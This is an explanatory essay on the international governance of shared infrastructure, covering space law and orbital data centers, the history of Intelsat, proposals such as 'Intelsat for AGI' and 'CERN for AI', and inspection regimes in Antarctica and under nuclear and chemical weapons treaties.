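# International Governance of Shared Computing and Space Infrastructure

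## What is shared, who owns it and which law applies

Many states want to use facilities that few can build themselves, because the facilities cost so much or need particular locations. Examples include large computing centers, satellites in useful orbits, and stations in regions such as Antarctica and the Moon, where no state has undisputed authority over the ground. The international governance of this infrastructure is the set of rules states use to decide who may build it, who may use it and how outsiders can check what happens inside. States signed a treaty for Antarctica in 1959 and one for outer space in 1967. Computing has no such treaty, but companies now put computers into satellites, which brings some computing under space law because of where it happens.

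### Three kinds of facility

Compute means the chips, power and networks that run AI and other large calculations. A well-known example is Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines to generate its own. Shortages of both chips and power are typical, because very few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips and a large new grid connection can take years.

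One example of an orbital asset is the set of ten satellites that Kepler Communications, a Toronto company, launched on January 11, 2026. Each weighs about 300 kilograms, carries processors and storage, and sends data by laser to other spacecraft and to the ground, according to the company's *Kepler Successfully Launches First Tranche of Optical Relay Satellites* (2026). Together they form a small orbital data center, a group of satellites that carry computing hardware and sell its output. Operators compete for orbits with a low risk of collision and for radio frequencies that nobody else is using. The tracking site N2YO was following 34,142 objects on May 18, 2026 (*AETHER-10*, 2026). *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) puts the number of satellites at nearly 18,000, so roughly half of the tracked objects are something else, mostly spent rocket stages and fragments.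 The number of satellites may become much larger, since the American regulator has approved up to a million data center satellites for SpaceX alone, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*.

The United States runs the Amundsen–Scott station at the South Pole on ice that several other states claim, under a treaty that puts those claims on hold. Good sites and the transport to reach them are scarce. Aircraft normally fly in only during the southern summer, so the winter crew goes months without deliveries. The equivalent sites on the Moon would be a few ridges near the south pole that get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that probably hold ice.

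### Why an orbit is not like a data center

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep users out. Computing time is both. While a chip trains a company's model, it cannot run a university's climate simulation, and the operator can shut anyone out by locking a door or cancelling a password. So whoever runs the computing center sets the rules on who may use it, for how long and at what price. A state that dislikes those rules can bargain with the owner or the owner's government, or build its own center.

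Orbits are also rival, but their use can create lasting hazards. One more satellite at an empty altitude barely affects other operators, but the ten-thousandth at a busy one means more avoidance manoeuvres for everybody. A collision scatters fragments that may endanger passing spacecraft for years, whereas using an hour of computing denies it to others but leaves no hazard behind. A sharper difference is that nobody can close off an altitude, and no state may lawfully claim one. Economists call a resource that is rival but hard to close off a common-pool resource, and fish on the high seas are the textbook case. The usual fear is overuse, because each operator gets the full benefit of its own satellite and bears only a small part of the crowding. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, warns that debris could make low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers, unusable. With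 a data center, the fear is instead that the owner may keep out people who would have used it well.

Radio frequencies and remote sites fall between resources that anyone can use and resources that others can be kept from using. Physics does not stop a second transmitter from using an occupied frequency, but governments license the ground stations on their territory and can refuse. In practice, a station's crew keeps others off its site, whatever the law. Article 9 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, printed in the treaty collection of the United Nations (2002), addresses this by limiting a station to the area it needs and forbidding it to block other states' passage. Few states ratified the agreement, and none of them is a spacefaring power by Sandler's account, so the rule binds hardly anyone who might build a station.

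### One satellite from launch to customer

Ownership is only one form of power over a satellite. Ownership is title to the satellite, while jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for it. Physical control is the ability to make it do something, and a right of use is permission to benefit from it, usually under a contract. One person may hold all of these except jurisdiction for a family house, but the arrangement is more complicated for AETHER-10, one of Kepler's ten satellites, which orbits at an altitude of about 610 kilometers.

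Kepler owns it, and not all of Kepler's investors are private. *Kepler Series D raises $615 million, may be Canada's first space unicorn* (Boucher, 2026) lists three Crown corporations (companies owned by the Canadian state) and two pension plans among the backers of the November 2026 funding round. Their shares give them a claim on the company and its profits, but not ownership of its satellites or login access to them.

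A SpaceX rocket launched AETHER-10 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, which involved a second state, the United States. Under the space treaties, a launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so a single satellite can have several. These states share liability. They must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but for damage to another spacecraft only if they were at fault. If two states launched an object jointly, the victim may claim the whole sum from either. The launching states must also agree which one of them will enter the object in its national register. That state becomes the state of registry and keeps jurisdiction and control over the object.

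Canada has regularly taken this role for Kepler. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2022), a notice from Canada, covers nineteen of the company's satellites. Canada registered all nineteen, although the other launching states were China, India, France, Russia, Kazakhstan and the United States. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2024) records that Canada also registered two more, launched from Vandenberg in November 2023. The tracking site N2YO lists AETHER-10 under Canada too, but its listing has no legal force.

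Outsiders can learn little from this system, and the information may come late. Kepler's first satellite was launched in January 2018 but did not appear in the UN register until June 2022. States must report the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function", which for each of these 21 satellites is "data transfer and technology". No treaty requires a state to report whether a satellite carries computers, or how many.

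A satellite's use of radio can involve a third government, because the state that files for the frequencies need not be the state that registers the satellite. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates frequencies between states, and a company can approach it only through one of them. De Selding reports in *Canada’s Kepler asks ITU for deadline extension after propulsion defect* that Canada's telecommunications agency asked the ITU to extend Kepler's deadline after two of the company's test satellites had a propulsion defect. But Kepler filed through Germany for a planned constellation of more than 114,000 satellites, according to de Selding's *Kepler Communications, through Germany, registers 114,852-satellite S-band LEO constellation at ITU*.

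The company keeps physical control, which depends on equipment on the ground. In *Kepler response to request for additional information* (2025), a letter to the British regulator Ofcom about some of its radio payloads, Kepler Communications said that nobody else could set the payloads' transmitting frequency and that they transmitted only when pointing at a ground station under its control. It also promised to follow Ofcom's instructions if its signals degraded other operators' services. Britain had neither launched nor registered any of the satellites in Canada's two notices, but it still had bargaining power because a company needs a country's license to serve that country by radio.

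By April 2026 Kepler had 18 customers and about 40 Nvidia processors spread over the ten satellites, according to Çelebi (2026), in *Kepler Communications deploys first major GPU cluster in orbit*. One customer, the startup Sophia Space, was testing its own software there. In August Kepler announced that it was selling real-time computing in orbit to businesses and governments, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online*. Some users also bring hardware. The American firm Axiom Space, which presents its project in *Orbital Data Centers*, launched its first two data center nodes with Kepler's satellites and holds options on further slots, according to Aviation Week's *Axiom Space Launch Data Centers Within Kepler Laser Relay Network*. One company's computer can therefore travel inside another company's satellite. If the computer fails and a client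 loses data, the space treaties are of little help, because they deal with physical damage and leave lost data and interrupted service to contracts, as the Lisbon lawyers Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) point out in *In orbit*.

Suppose that Canada wanted to stop a calculation that an American customer was running on AETHER-10. Canada would have jurisdiction over the satellite, assuming that it registered this one like the others, but Kepler sends the commands, so the government would have to order the company to act. Kepler might then owe the customer compensation. The United States could order the customer to stop because the customer is an American firm, but it would not have the authority over the satellite that comes with registration. The pension plans, which own part of Kepler, could do little except complain to its board.

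### The Outer Space Treaty

Most of the relevant law goes back to the Outer Space Treaty, a short text that opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on January 27, 1967, and entered into force that October. It has more than 110 parties. Sandler calls it deliberately open-ended.

Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space freely, on an equal basis and without discrimination, so no state needs another's permission to launch. It also requires them to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, but it contains no procedure for sharing any benefit. States with rockets have an obvious interest in the freedom to use space, while states without them have an obvious interest in the requirement to benefit all countries.

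Article II bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A satellite's owner acquires no title to its orbit, even after using it for twenty years. The scope of the ban is disputed. The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract in space, but Sandler notes that some states and scholars consider these laws incompatible with the treaty.

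Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A government must therefore keep supervising a company after licensing it. When states act through an international organization, both the organization and its participating members are responsible, and any group of states planning a joint facility in orbit would have to accept this. A weakness of the article is that it does not define "appropriate". *Space-based Data Centers*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project's industry-backed policy blog, says the term is usually read to mean the state where the operator is registered. It warns that companies may look for a flag of convenience, as shipowners do.

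Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control to the state of registry and leaves ownership as it was before launch. On the usual reading, the company's home state is responsible for supervision, while the state that registered the object has jurisdiction over it. For Kepler, both are Canada. They could be different states if Kepler sold a satellite to a foreign firm, because only a launching state can be the state of registry, and the buyer's government might have had nothing to do with the launch.

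Article IX is the closest the treaty comes to a rule on how states' space activities may affect one another. It requires states to act with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other states. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause harmful interference must consult before going ahead, and a state that fears interference from another state's plan may request consultation. However, the planning state makes the first judgment about whether its activity could interfere, and the article does not oblige it to change its plans after consulting. Article XII provides for visits to stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not to satellites in orbit.

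### Computing on the ground

The location of a data center on land settles most of these questions. Colossus, for example, is subject to Tennessee and US law, whatever the nationality of its shareholders. The host state can inspect the site or cut its power without consulting anyone abroad. Other governments have some influence, for instance by restricting exports of AI chips or setting conditions on the use of their citizens' personal data, but they have to exercise it from outside the host state's territory.

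No treaty specifically governs compute. There is no international register of computing centers, and states have no duty to consult each other before building a center and no agreed right to visit one or receive a share of its output. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit compute or allocate it among states.

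Writers disagree about how the two bodies of law apply to data in orbit. LaRivee and Petit, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, argue that no legal framework settles who owns the data or where they may go, because the treaties cover objects that states launch, not data. Lupi and de Sá e Frade, who are lawyers, see several layers of law, starting with the state of registry and continuing through data protection, cybersecurity and telecommunications rules. Their view seems more accurate, because a processor in orbit sits in an object under some state's jurisdiction and its operator has a home government. But there is no rule for choosing between governments when several have a claim. It is unclear, for example, whether the European Union would treat the processing of a resident's data on a Canadian satellite as an export of those data to Canada.

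### Three tools and four positions

States that want a say over facilities they do not own have three main tools. Inspection lets outsiders visit a facility or take measurements to check what it contains or does. Access rules divide time, places or frequencies among users. Decision-making rules set who votes on these matters, how much each vote counts, and who rules on disputes. An agreement can combine these tools. The four main positions on how to govern scarce infrastructure differ largely over which tools to rely on and who should hold title.

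Supporters of joint ownership want states to build and own the most important facilities together and decide as members how to use them. Supporters of inspection would let the present owners keep title, provided outsiders can check what they do. Advocates for latecomers want orbits, frequencies or computing time set aside for countries that cannot yet use them. Defenders of national licensing think each government should authorize and supervise its own companies, and international bodies should do little more than coordinate.

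## The case for joint ownership by states

Supporters of joint ownership usually begin with cost. A state that cannot afford a large computing center has to rent computing power, but twenty such states might build a center together. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that a European center able to compete with the leading American companies would cost €30–35 billion over three years, which they consider too much for any single European government or company.

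States could also share costs by renting together, but renting would not give them a legal say in how the infrastructure is run. A co-owner has votes, access to the accounts and a claim on the assets, while a customer has a contract that the owner may decline to renew. A government that worries about a foreign data center can now only press for changes from outside, but as a co-owner it would have a right to help decide what the center does.

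A further argument applies mainly to AI. Rival developers have a reason to cut safety tests short, since a competitor may not wait for them. A single joint project could pause for a few months without losing its lead if its members had given up their separate projects. This argument supports a joint monopoly, but not a joint facility that competes with other developers.

States already run some expensive facilities together, such as the International Space Station. The most useful precedent for AI is probably Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. It sold a commercial service, its members voted according to their stakes, and the United States chose to share a technology it could have developed alone.

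### Intelsat, 1964–2001

In the early 1960s AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellite network. Its medium-altitude satellites would have mainly served the busy routes between America and Europe. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Kennedy administration disliked the plan because it wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union and a network that also reached developing countries, where it hoped to win influence. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with foreign partners.

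The Americans kept the talks small and avoided the United Nations, where they expected the Soviet Union to stall and developing countries to demand one vote per state. They insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Europeans considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted terms that favored the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate within a few years. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964.

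The members agreed to split an estimated cost of $200 million according to fixed percentages, called quotas. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, printed by the UK Foreign Office (1966), gives Britain a quota of 8.4%, so it owed $16.8 million for its part in a worldwide network. Ireland, with 0.35%, owed $700,000. If costs rose above the estimate, a member could refuse to pay more, but its quota would shrink.

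In return, each member owned a share of the satellites and the equipment that controlled them. Everyone who used the satellites, members included, paid a charge per unit of capacity. The charge covered running costs and repaid the capital with a return, which went to members according to quota, so even a country that made few calls could earn something. Members could use inventions from the jointly funded contracts in the joint system without paying royalties. Their companies had a claim to a proportionate share of the contracts only if their bids matched the others on quality, price and delivery.

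Each member's share of the votes equalled its quota, and the American quota was larger than all the others combined. Forethought gives the American quota as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the annex to the agreement gives 61.0%, and the arithmetic supports the annex. Newcomers could take at most 17% in total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the United States would always keep at least 83% of its original quota. That is 50.6% if it started with 61.0%, but only 49.9%, less than a majority, if it started with 60.1%.

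With a guaranteed majority, the United States could block anything, and it could carry ordinary decisions alone as long as members with another 8.5 percentage points of the vote attended the meeting. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, user rates, large contracts and launches, it needed at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so at least four points had to come from Europe, which held the remaining 30.5.

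A united Europe could therefore block a contract, but only temporarily. If the members had not decided after 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellite for global coverage. The three non-European allies could supply 8.5 points by themselves, at least until newcomers diluted their quotas. Forethought reports that the members took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have influenced those decisions, since members have little reason to hold a vote when they know who would win.

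Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, eight months after the signing, partly because Comsat had ordered it beforehand. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The agreement's target for basic global coverage was late 1967, so the project was about two years late, but it still achieved worldwide service seven years after Congress passed the law that started it.

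The promised renegotiation also took place, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), a member's investment followed its use of the satellites, and all users paid the same rate for the same type of service. An assembly with one vote per state discussed general policy, while a board with weighted voting ran the business. By 1999 the American share had fallen to 22%, according to *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005), a history of the organization's last years.

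So a dominant state agreed to give up its majority and kept its word. But the Americans had expected their technical lead to shrink anyway, and they cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same bargain.

Competition eventually ended the joint ownership. The members had agreed to consult Intelsat before setting up separate international systems that might cause it "significant economic harm". Katkin describes this requirement as a veto that Intelsat probably could not have enforced, and the agreement provided only for recommendations. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required competing systems. All of Intelsat's 109 members except the United States backed a resolution against such systems on routes between the United States and Europe,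 but the American regulator approved one anyway. The American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year AT&T completed the first fiber-optic cable across an ocean. By 2000 Intelsat owned only nineteen of more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot.

Competitors complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and that nobody could sue it. Its managers also thought its treaty status was a handicap. The board gave seven reasons for giving up that status, among them slow procedures that competitors could watch, a lack of access to the stock market, and the owners' unlimited liability, which made them cautious. The member states resolved in 1999 to turn Intelsat into a company, and a year later the US Congress barred it from expanding its American services until it became one. On July 18, 2001, Intelsat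 transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and the members received shares in proportion to their investments, according to *Telecommunications*, Hecker's (2005) testimony for the audit office of Congress. Private investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. A small treaty organization survived to ensure that the company kept serving poor countries that had no other carrier.

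The members thus got a working network and, later, shares they could sell. This history raises two problems for anyone who hopes to repeat the experiment with AI. First, joint ownership lasted only as long as a global network was too risky for private companies or governments kept them out, whereas private companies already own almost all AI chips. Second, the state that had led the joint system later broke the system's monopoly.

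### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill nevertheless uses Intelsat as the model for his design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He supports the project only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong, but he wants a worked-out plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

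The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but the proposal leaves it out as a founder so that China is more likely to join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. The draft treaty sets the limit for outside training without permission at 10^27 calculations.

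Countries that did not join but respected the limit would be "in good standing". They would get cheap access to some of the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that neither joined nor respected the limit would lose all trade in AI and AI products.

The United States would own 52%, and the other founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to further countries, companies and individuals. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to a built-in mechanism for shutting down the computers remotely. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained AI)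 and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

Shares carry votes, and most decisions need only a simple majority. If all shares are voted, the United States has 52%, so it could usually decide alone. Major decisions need two thirds. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting the principles the AI must follow, and releasing a model. With all the other founders, the United States reaches 67%, just above the 66.7% required. Eight countries would share the other founders' 15%, so losing almost any one of them would force the United States to look for votes elsewhere.

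It is less clear what happens when some shares do not vote. Companies and individuals may buy from the 23% but get no votes, and the design does not settle whether their shares still count toward the total. Nor does it settle whether the reserved 10% votes. The results differ widely:

| Which shares count as votes | Total | US alone | US and all other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
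| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count toward the vote total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and pass the two-thirds mark alone. This would happen once companies held 22% of all shares, or 12% if the reserved shares did not vote either. The United States would also start with 67.5% on the first day, before companies had bought any shares, unless unsold shares counted toward the total.

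The only legal restraint would then be a separate rule that at least two thirds of the founding members, each counting once, must also agree to a major decision. The United States would need five of the other eight. However, this rule is only in the main text of the proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share, and it also omits the remote shutdown and the division of the weights. Because the draft lists treaty amendments as major decisions, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the agreement by itself.

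This looks like an oversight that a sentence or two would fix. Intelsat's negotiators avoided the problem by requiring decisions to have a set margin of votes above the largest member's own. The United States therefore always needed 12.5 or 8.5 points from other members, however the other shares changed. The same formula would work here, and nobody would have to decide which shares belong in the total.

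MacAskill suggests that the United States might join to share costs, gain access to foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. He also lists threats that its allies could make, such as withholding the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. The Europeans who negotiated Intelsat in 1964 had no comparable leverage. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close. Stronger allies might also hold out for better terms, which would make the negotiations slower than Intelsat's.

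### "CERN for AI"

European proposals for joint ownership usually take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. They range from an institute that tests other people's models to a full competitor of the American AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has developed a plan for such a competitor. Its first report set out a budget, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then set out the institution's design.

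The main aim is to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. Juijn and colleagues argue that private companies mostly copy one another's methods and that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliable. A public laboratory could pursue three to ten neglected lines of research at once, such as methods for interpreting what happens inside a model or for proving mathematically that it stays within set limits. The think tank also hopes to strengthen Europe's economy and make it less dependent on American providers.

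Their budget is €31.5 billion for three years. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, which were its newest when they wrote in 2024. Buildings and cooling account for €6.5 billion, connections between the chips €5 billion, a staff of 3,000 €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion. The equipment would be housed at one to five sites because chips working on the same model have to exchange data at very high speed, though every member would like its own site.

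The sum is large for a public laboratory but modest for the industry, where Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The spending would also have to be repeated, because AI chips last about four years on average. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for long-term commitments. They expect the EU and the member governments to provide most of the early money, with contributions from private partners and later some income from licenses and rented computing time.

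They recommend a Joint Undertaking as the legal form, a type of EU research and technology body allowed under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can take public and private money, pay competitive salaries and admit countries outside the EU. They propose Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside the EU and its close associates. Political representatives of the member states would sit on the board, with votes weighted partly by each state's investment. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director but stay out of daily business, so that governments could not steer research money to their own industries.

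Both designs rely on weighted voting and contributions from several states. Intelsat for AGI would include the leading country and close down projects outside the venture, while CERN for AI would add a European project alongside the American and Chinese ones. The argument that joint ownership would reduce the number of rivals therefore supports only the first design. The case for the second has to depend on cost, research and giving Europeans a say.

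### A distraction, too slow, or too powerful

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI see joint laboratories as a distraction. They think the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research. They expect a new public laboratory to lag some generations behind the leading companies and leave those companies' incentives unchanged. Merging the leading companies under an agreed pause would change the incentives, but they think the companies would never accept it. The campaigners would start with a treaty that bans the most dangerous activities and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

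The European think tank answers that regulation cannot make AI reliable if nobody knows how. That is a fair defense of the research, but it does not answer the objection about incentives, because CERN for AI would restrain nobody else. The objection is weaker against Intelsat for AGI, which includes a binding limit on training and offers countries something in return for respecting it. A treaty made up only of bans would need inducements from outside the treaty. But the limit works only if somebody can tell whether a country or company is secretly training a large model, so the project would need an inspectorate as much as the critics' treaty does.

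Others object that governments are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Intelsat shows that a small group can agree within two years if it postpones the hardest questions, and Petropoulos and colleagues add that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, was running ten months after it was proposed. Working quickly after the launch is harder. EuroHPC later struggled to hire specialists, and Intelsat's board cited slow decisions as a reason to give up its treaty status. The European design addresses this by giving a director the freedom to run daily business. Intelsat for AGI relies on the American majority, which lets the United States settle most questions without waiting for the other members.

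That majority makes the last objection harder to answer. A project with a monopoly on the most capable AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. MacAskill himself lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, would avoid a monopoly by opening private AI companies to investors from many countries. MacAskill replies that the realistic alternative may be a purely American government project, and that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship because each member fears the others and will demand checks.

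The reply is persuasive when the alternative is a purely American project, since even weak partners with votes and a share of the weights would restrain the United States somewhat. It is much less persuasive when the alternative is several competing companies, because no single body would then have a monopoly. The checks would also have to work against the United States, which would have the most machines. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, subject to its laws and protected by American guards. The design does not specify whether one founder could use the remote shutdown alone. If so, a small ally could halt the whole project over an unrelated dispute. If several founders had to agree, they would need to do so before the host government's engineers found a way to disconnect the shutdown mechanism.

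## The case for inspecting what others own

A joint AI project would still need inspectors inside the American data centers to check that nobody had disconnected the shutdown mechanism. Supporters of inspection therefore question whether states need joint ownership at all. With inspection alone, governments would have to negotiate who may enter, how often and what they may look at, but they would not have to buy out the present owners or agree on voting shares.

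A state that inspects a facility gets none of a co-owner's rights. It also needs a rule to check, such as a ban on weapons or a limit on the size of AI training runs, because otherwise its inspectors can only describe the facility. But what it learns about its rivals may be enough to make restraint possible, because a government that can see others keeping to a limit has less reason to break it first.

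### Antarctica

The broadest right of inspection in force is probably the one in Antarctica. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to all areas, including every station and its equipment, and to ships and aircraft while they load or unload. States may also observe from the air. Observers are nationals of the state that sends them, and only that state has jurisdiction over them, so the state they inspect cannot prosecute them. The right to send observers belongs to the twelve original signatories and to later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. Every party must announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment in advance, so observers can compare what they find with what was announced.

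Press and McGee (2026) point out in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, although it resisted such inspection of national facilities elsewhere. They see Article VII of the treaty as a precedent for the later treaties on outer space, intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons. Inspection was probably easier to accept in Antarctica because the few research stations there contained little that was secret.

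New Zealand carried out the first Antarctic inspection in 1963, at two American stations, and the United States inspected two Soviet stations the next year. There had been 60 inspections by February 2020, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, a paper published by the Washington think tank CSIS and written by the official who led that year's American inspection. One inspection can cover many sites, and Britain has visited 138 in eight inspections. Twelve countries took part in the first three decades and 22 in the next three. China has carried out two inspections, and Russia has carried out two jointly with the United States. The United States has inspected most often, with seventeen inspections up to 2020 by CSIS's count. The Modern War Institute at West Point counts sixteen up to 2026, perhaps because it groups the visits differently.

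Recent reports are reassuring. In 2020 the American team gave about 36 hours' notice before visiting a South Korean station, an Italian station and a Chinese station still under construction. All three let the team see everything. The inspectors found no weapons, explosives or military equipment and no violation of the rules on peaceful use. They met military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, but the treaty allows them to support research.

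The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections December 2023* describes a visit to the French station Dumont d'Urville, to a smaller station nearby and to the French supply ship. The Australians found that Dumont d'Urville fully complied with the treaty, but recommended that France treat the station's waste water and report more of its activities to other parties. They also queried a non-native plant on the ship. In January 2026 an American team spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. Muntean says in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026) that the aim was to answer questions about possible threats to American security.

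Sixty years without a serious scandal is a good record, but it is weak evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, because visits are rare. Antarctica has about 80 stations, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, and nobody had inspected Dumont d'Urville since 1995. The Australian Antarctic Division notes that Russia's Molodezhnaya station went uninspected from 1983 until an Australian team came in 2020. Some stations have never been inspected. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists obstacles including the cost of ships and aircraft, language, and the time of qualified experts. The Australians solved the transport problem in 2023 by traveling on the French ship they were inspecting, which left little chance of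 a surprise inspection.

The advance notices are also patchy. Only 10 of the 29 states entitled to vote filed an annual report in each of the ten years before 2023, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022, although it has since reported on two seasons. Much polar equipment has both civilian and military uses, so an inspector can confirm that a station has a satellite antenna but may not be able to tell whether a navy also uses the data. Inspectors would have the same problem with every chip in a data center.

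### Why nobody inspects satellites

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty applied the idea to the Moon in a weaker form. All stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies must be open to representatives of other parties, but only "on a basis of reciprocity" and after reasonable notice. Requiring notice is sensible where an unexpected landing could kill people. The reciprocity condition is less clear. It may mean only that a state that turns visitors away loses its own right to visit, or it may mean that a state needs its own station before it can ask to see another's, which would exclude nearly everyone. This has not mattered in practice so far because no state has a staffed station there.

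The article applies only "on the Moon and other celestial bodies", which excludes satellites orbiting the Earth. This suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which were already photographing each other from orbit and did not want others inspecting their cameras. Article IV of the same treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but a government that suspects a breach has no right to inspect the satellite and has to rely on telescopes, radar and spies. A satellite full of computers would also be exempt from inspection.

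France was one of two governments that later tried to fill the gap. In 1978 it proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have monitored arms agreements and crises from space on behalf of all states. UN experts drew up a three-stage plan in which the agency would first interpret images from other countries' satellites, then build its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites. The cost was small compared with military budgets, but the two superpowers, which had almost all the good images, both opposed the plan. They could already watch each other and did not want an international staff interpreting pictures of their bases.

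In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would keep staff at launch sites to examine payloads before launch, as part of a ban on weapons in space. The United States was developing space-based missile defenses and rejected the ban, so the inspectors would have had no rule to check payloads against. They would also have needed to look closely at spy satellites, which are among the most secret objects a government owns. Even then they might not have recognized a weapon, since almost any satellite that can maneuver can ram another. Both proposals failed mainly because the states with the most to inspect refused, and better technology would not have changed that.

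### How nuclear and chemical inspectors work

Most designs for an AI inspectorate borrow from two organizations that send inspectors into sensitive facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors.

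A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit routinely to count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books. They put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. The aim is to notice missing material early enough for other governments to react. Chemical weapons inspectors check declared stocks and factories in much the same way.

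Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover sites the host state has declared, so the convention also allows challenge inspections elsewhere. Any member may demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

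A procedure called managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, put away papers and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random. If it closes off part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. It can also delay their entry for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. That delay may be tolerable at a chemical plant, where traces are hard to remove, but an operator could delete a great many computer records in four and a half days.

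No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The accuser harms its diplomatic relations even if it is right, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states hold back when a great power backs the suspected violator.

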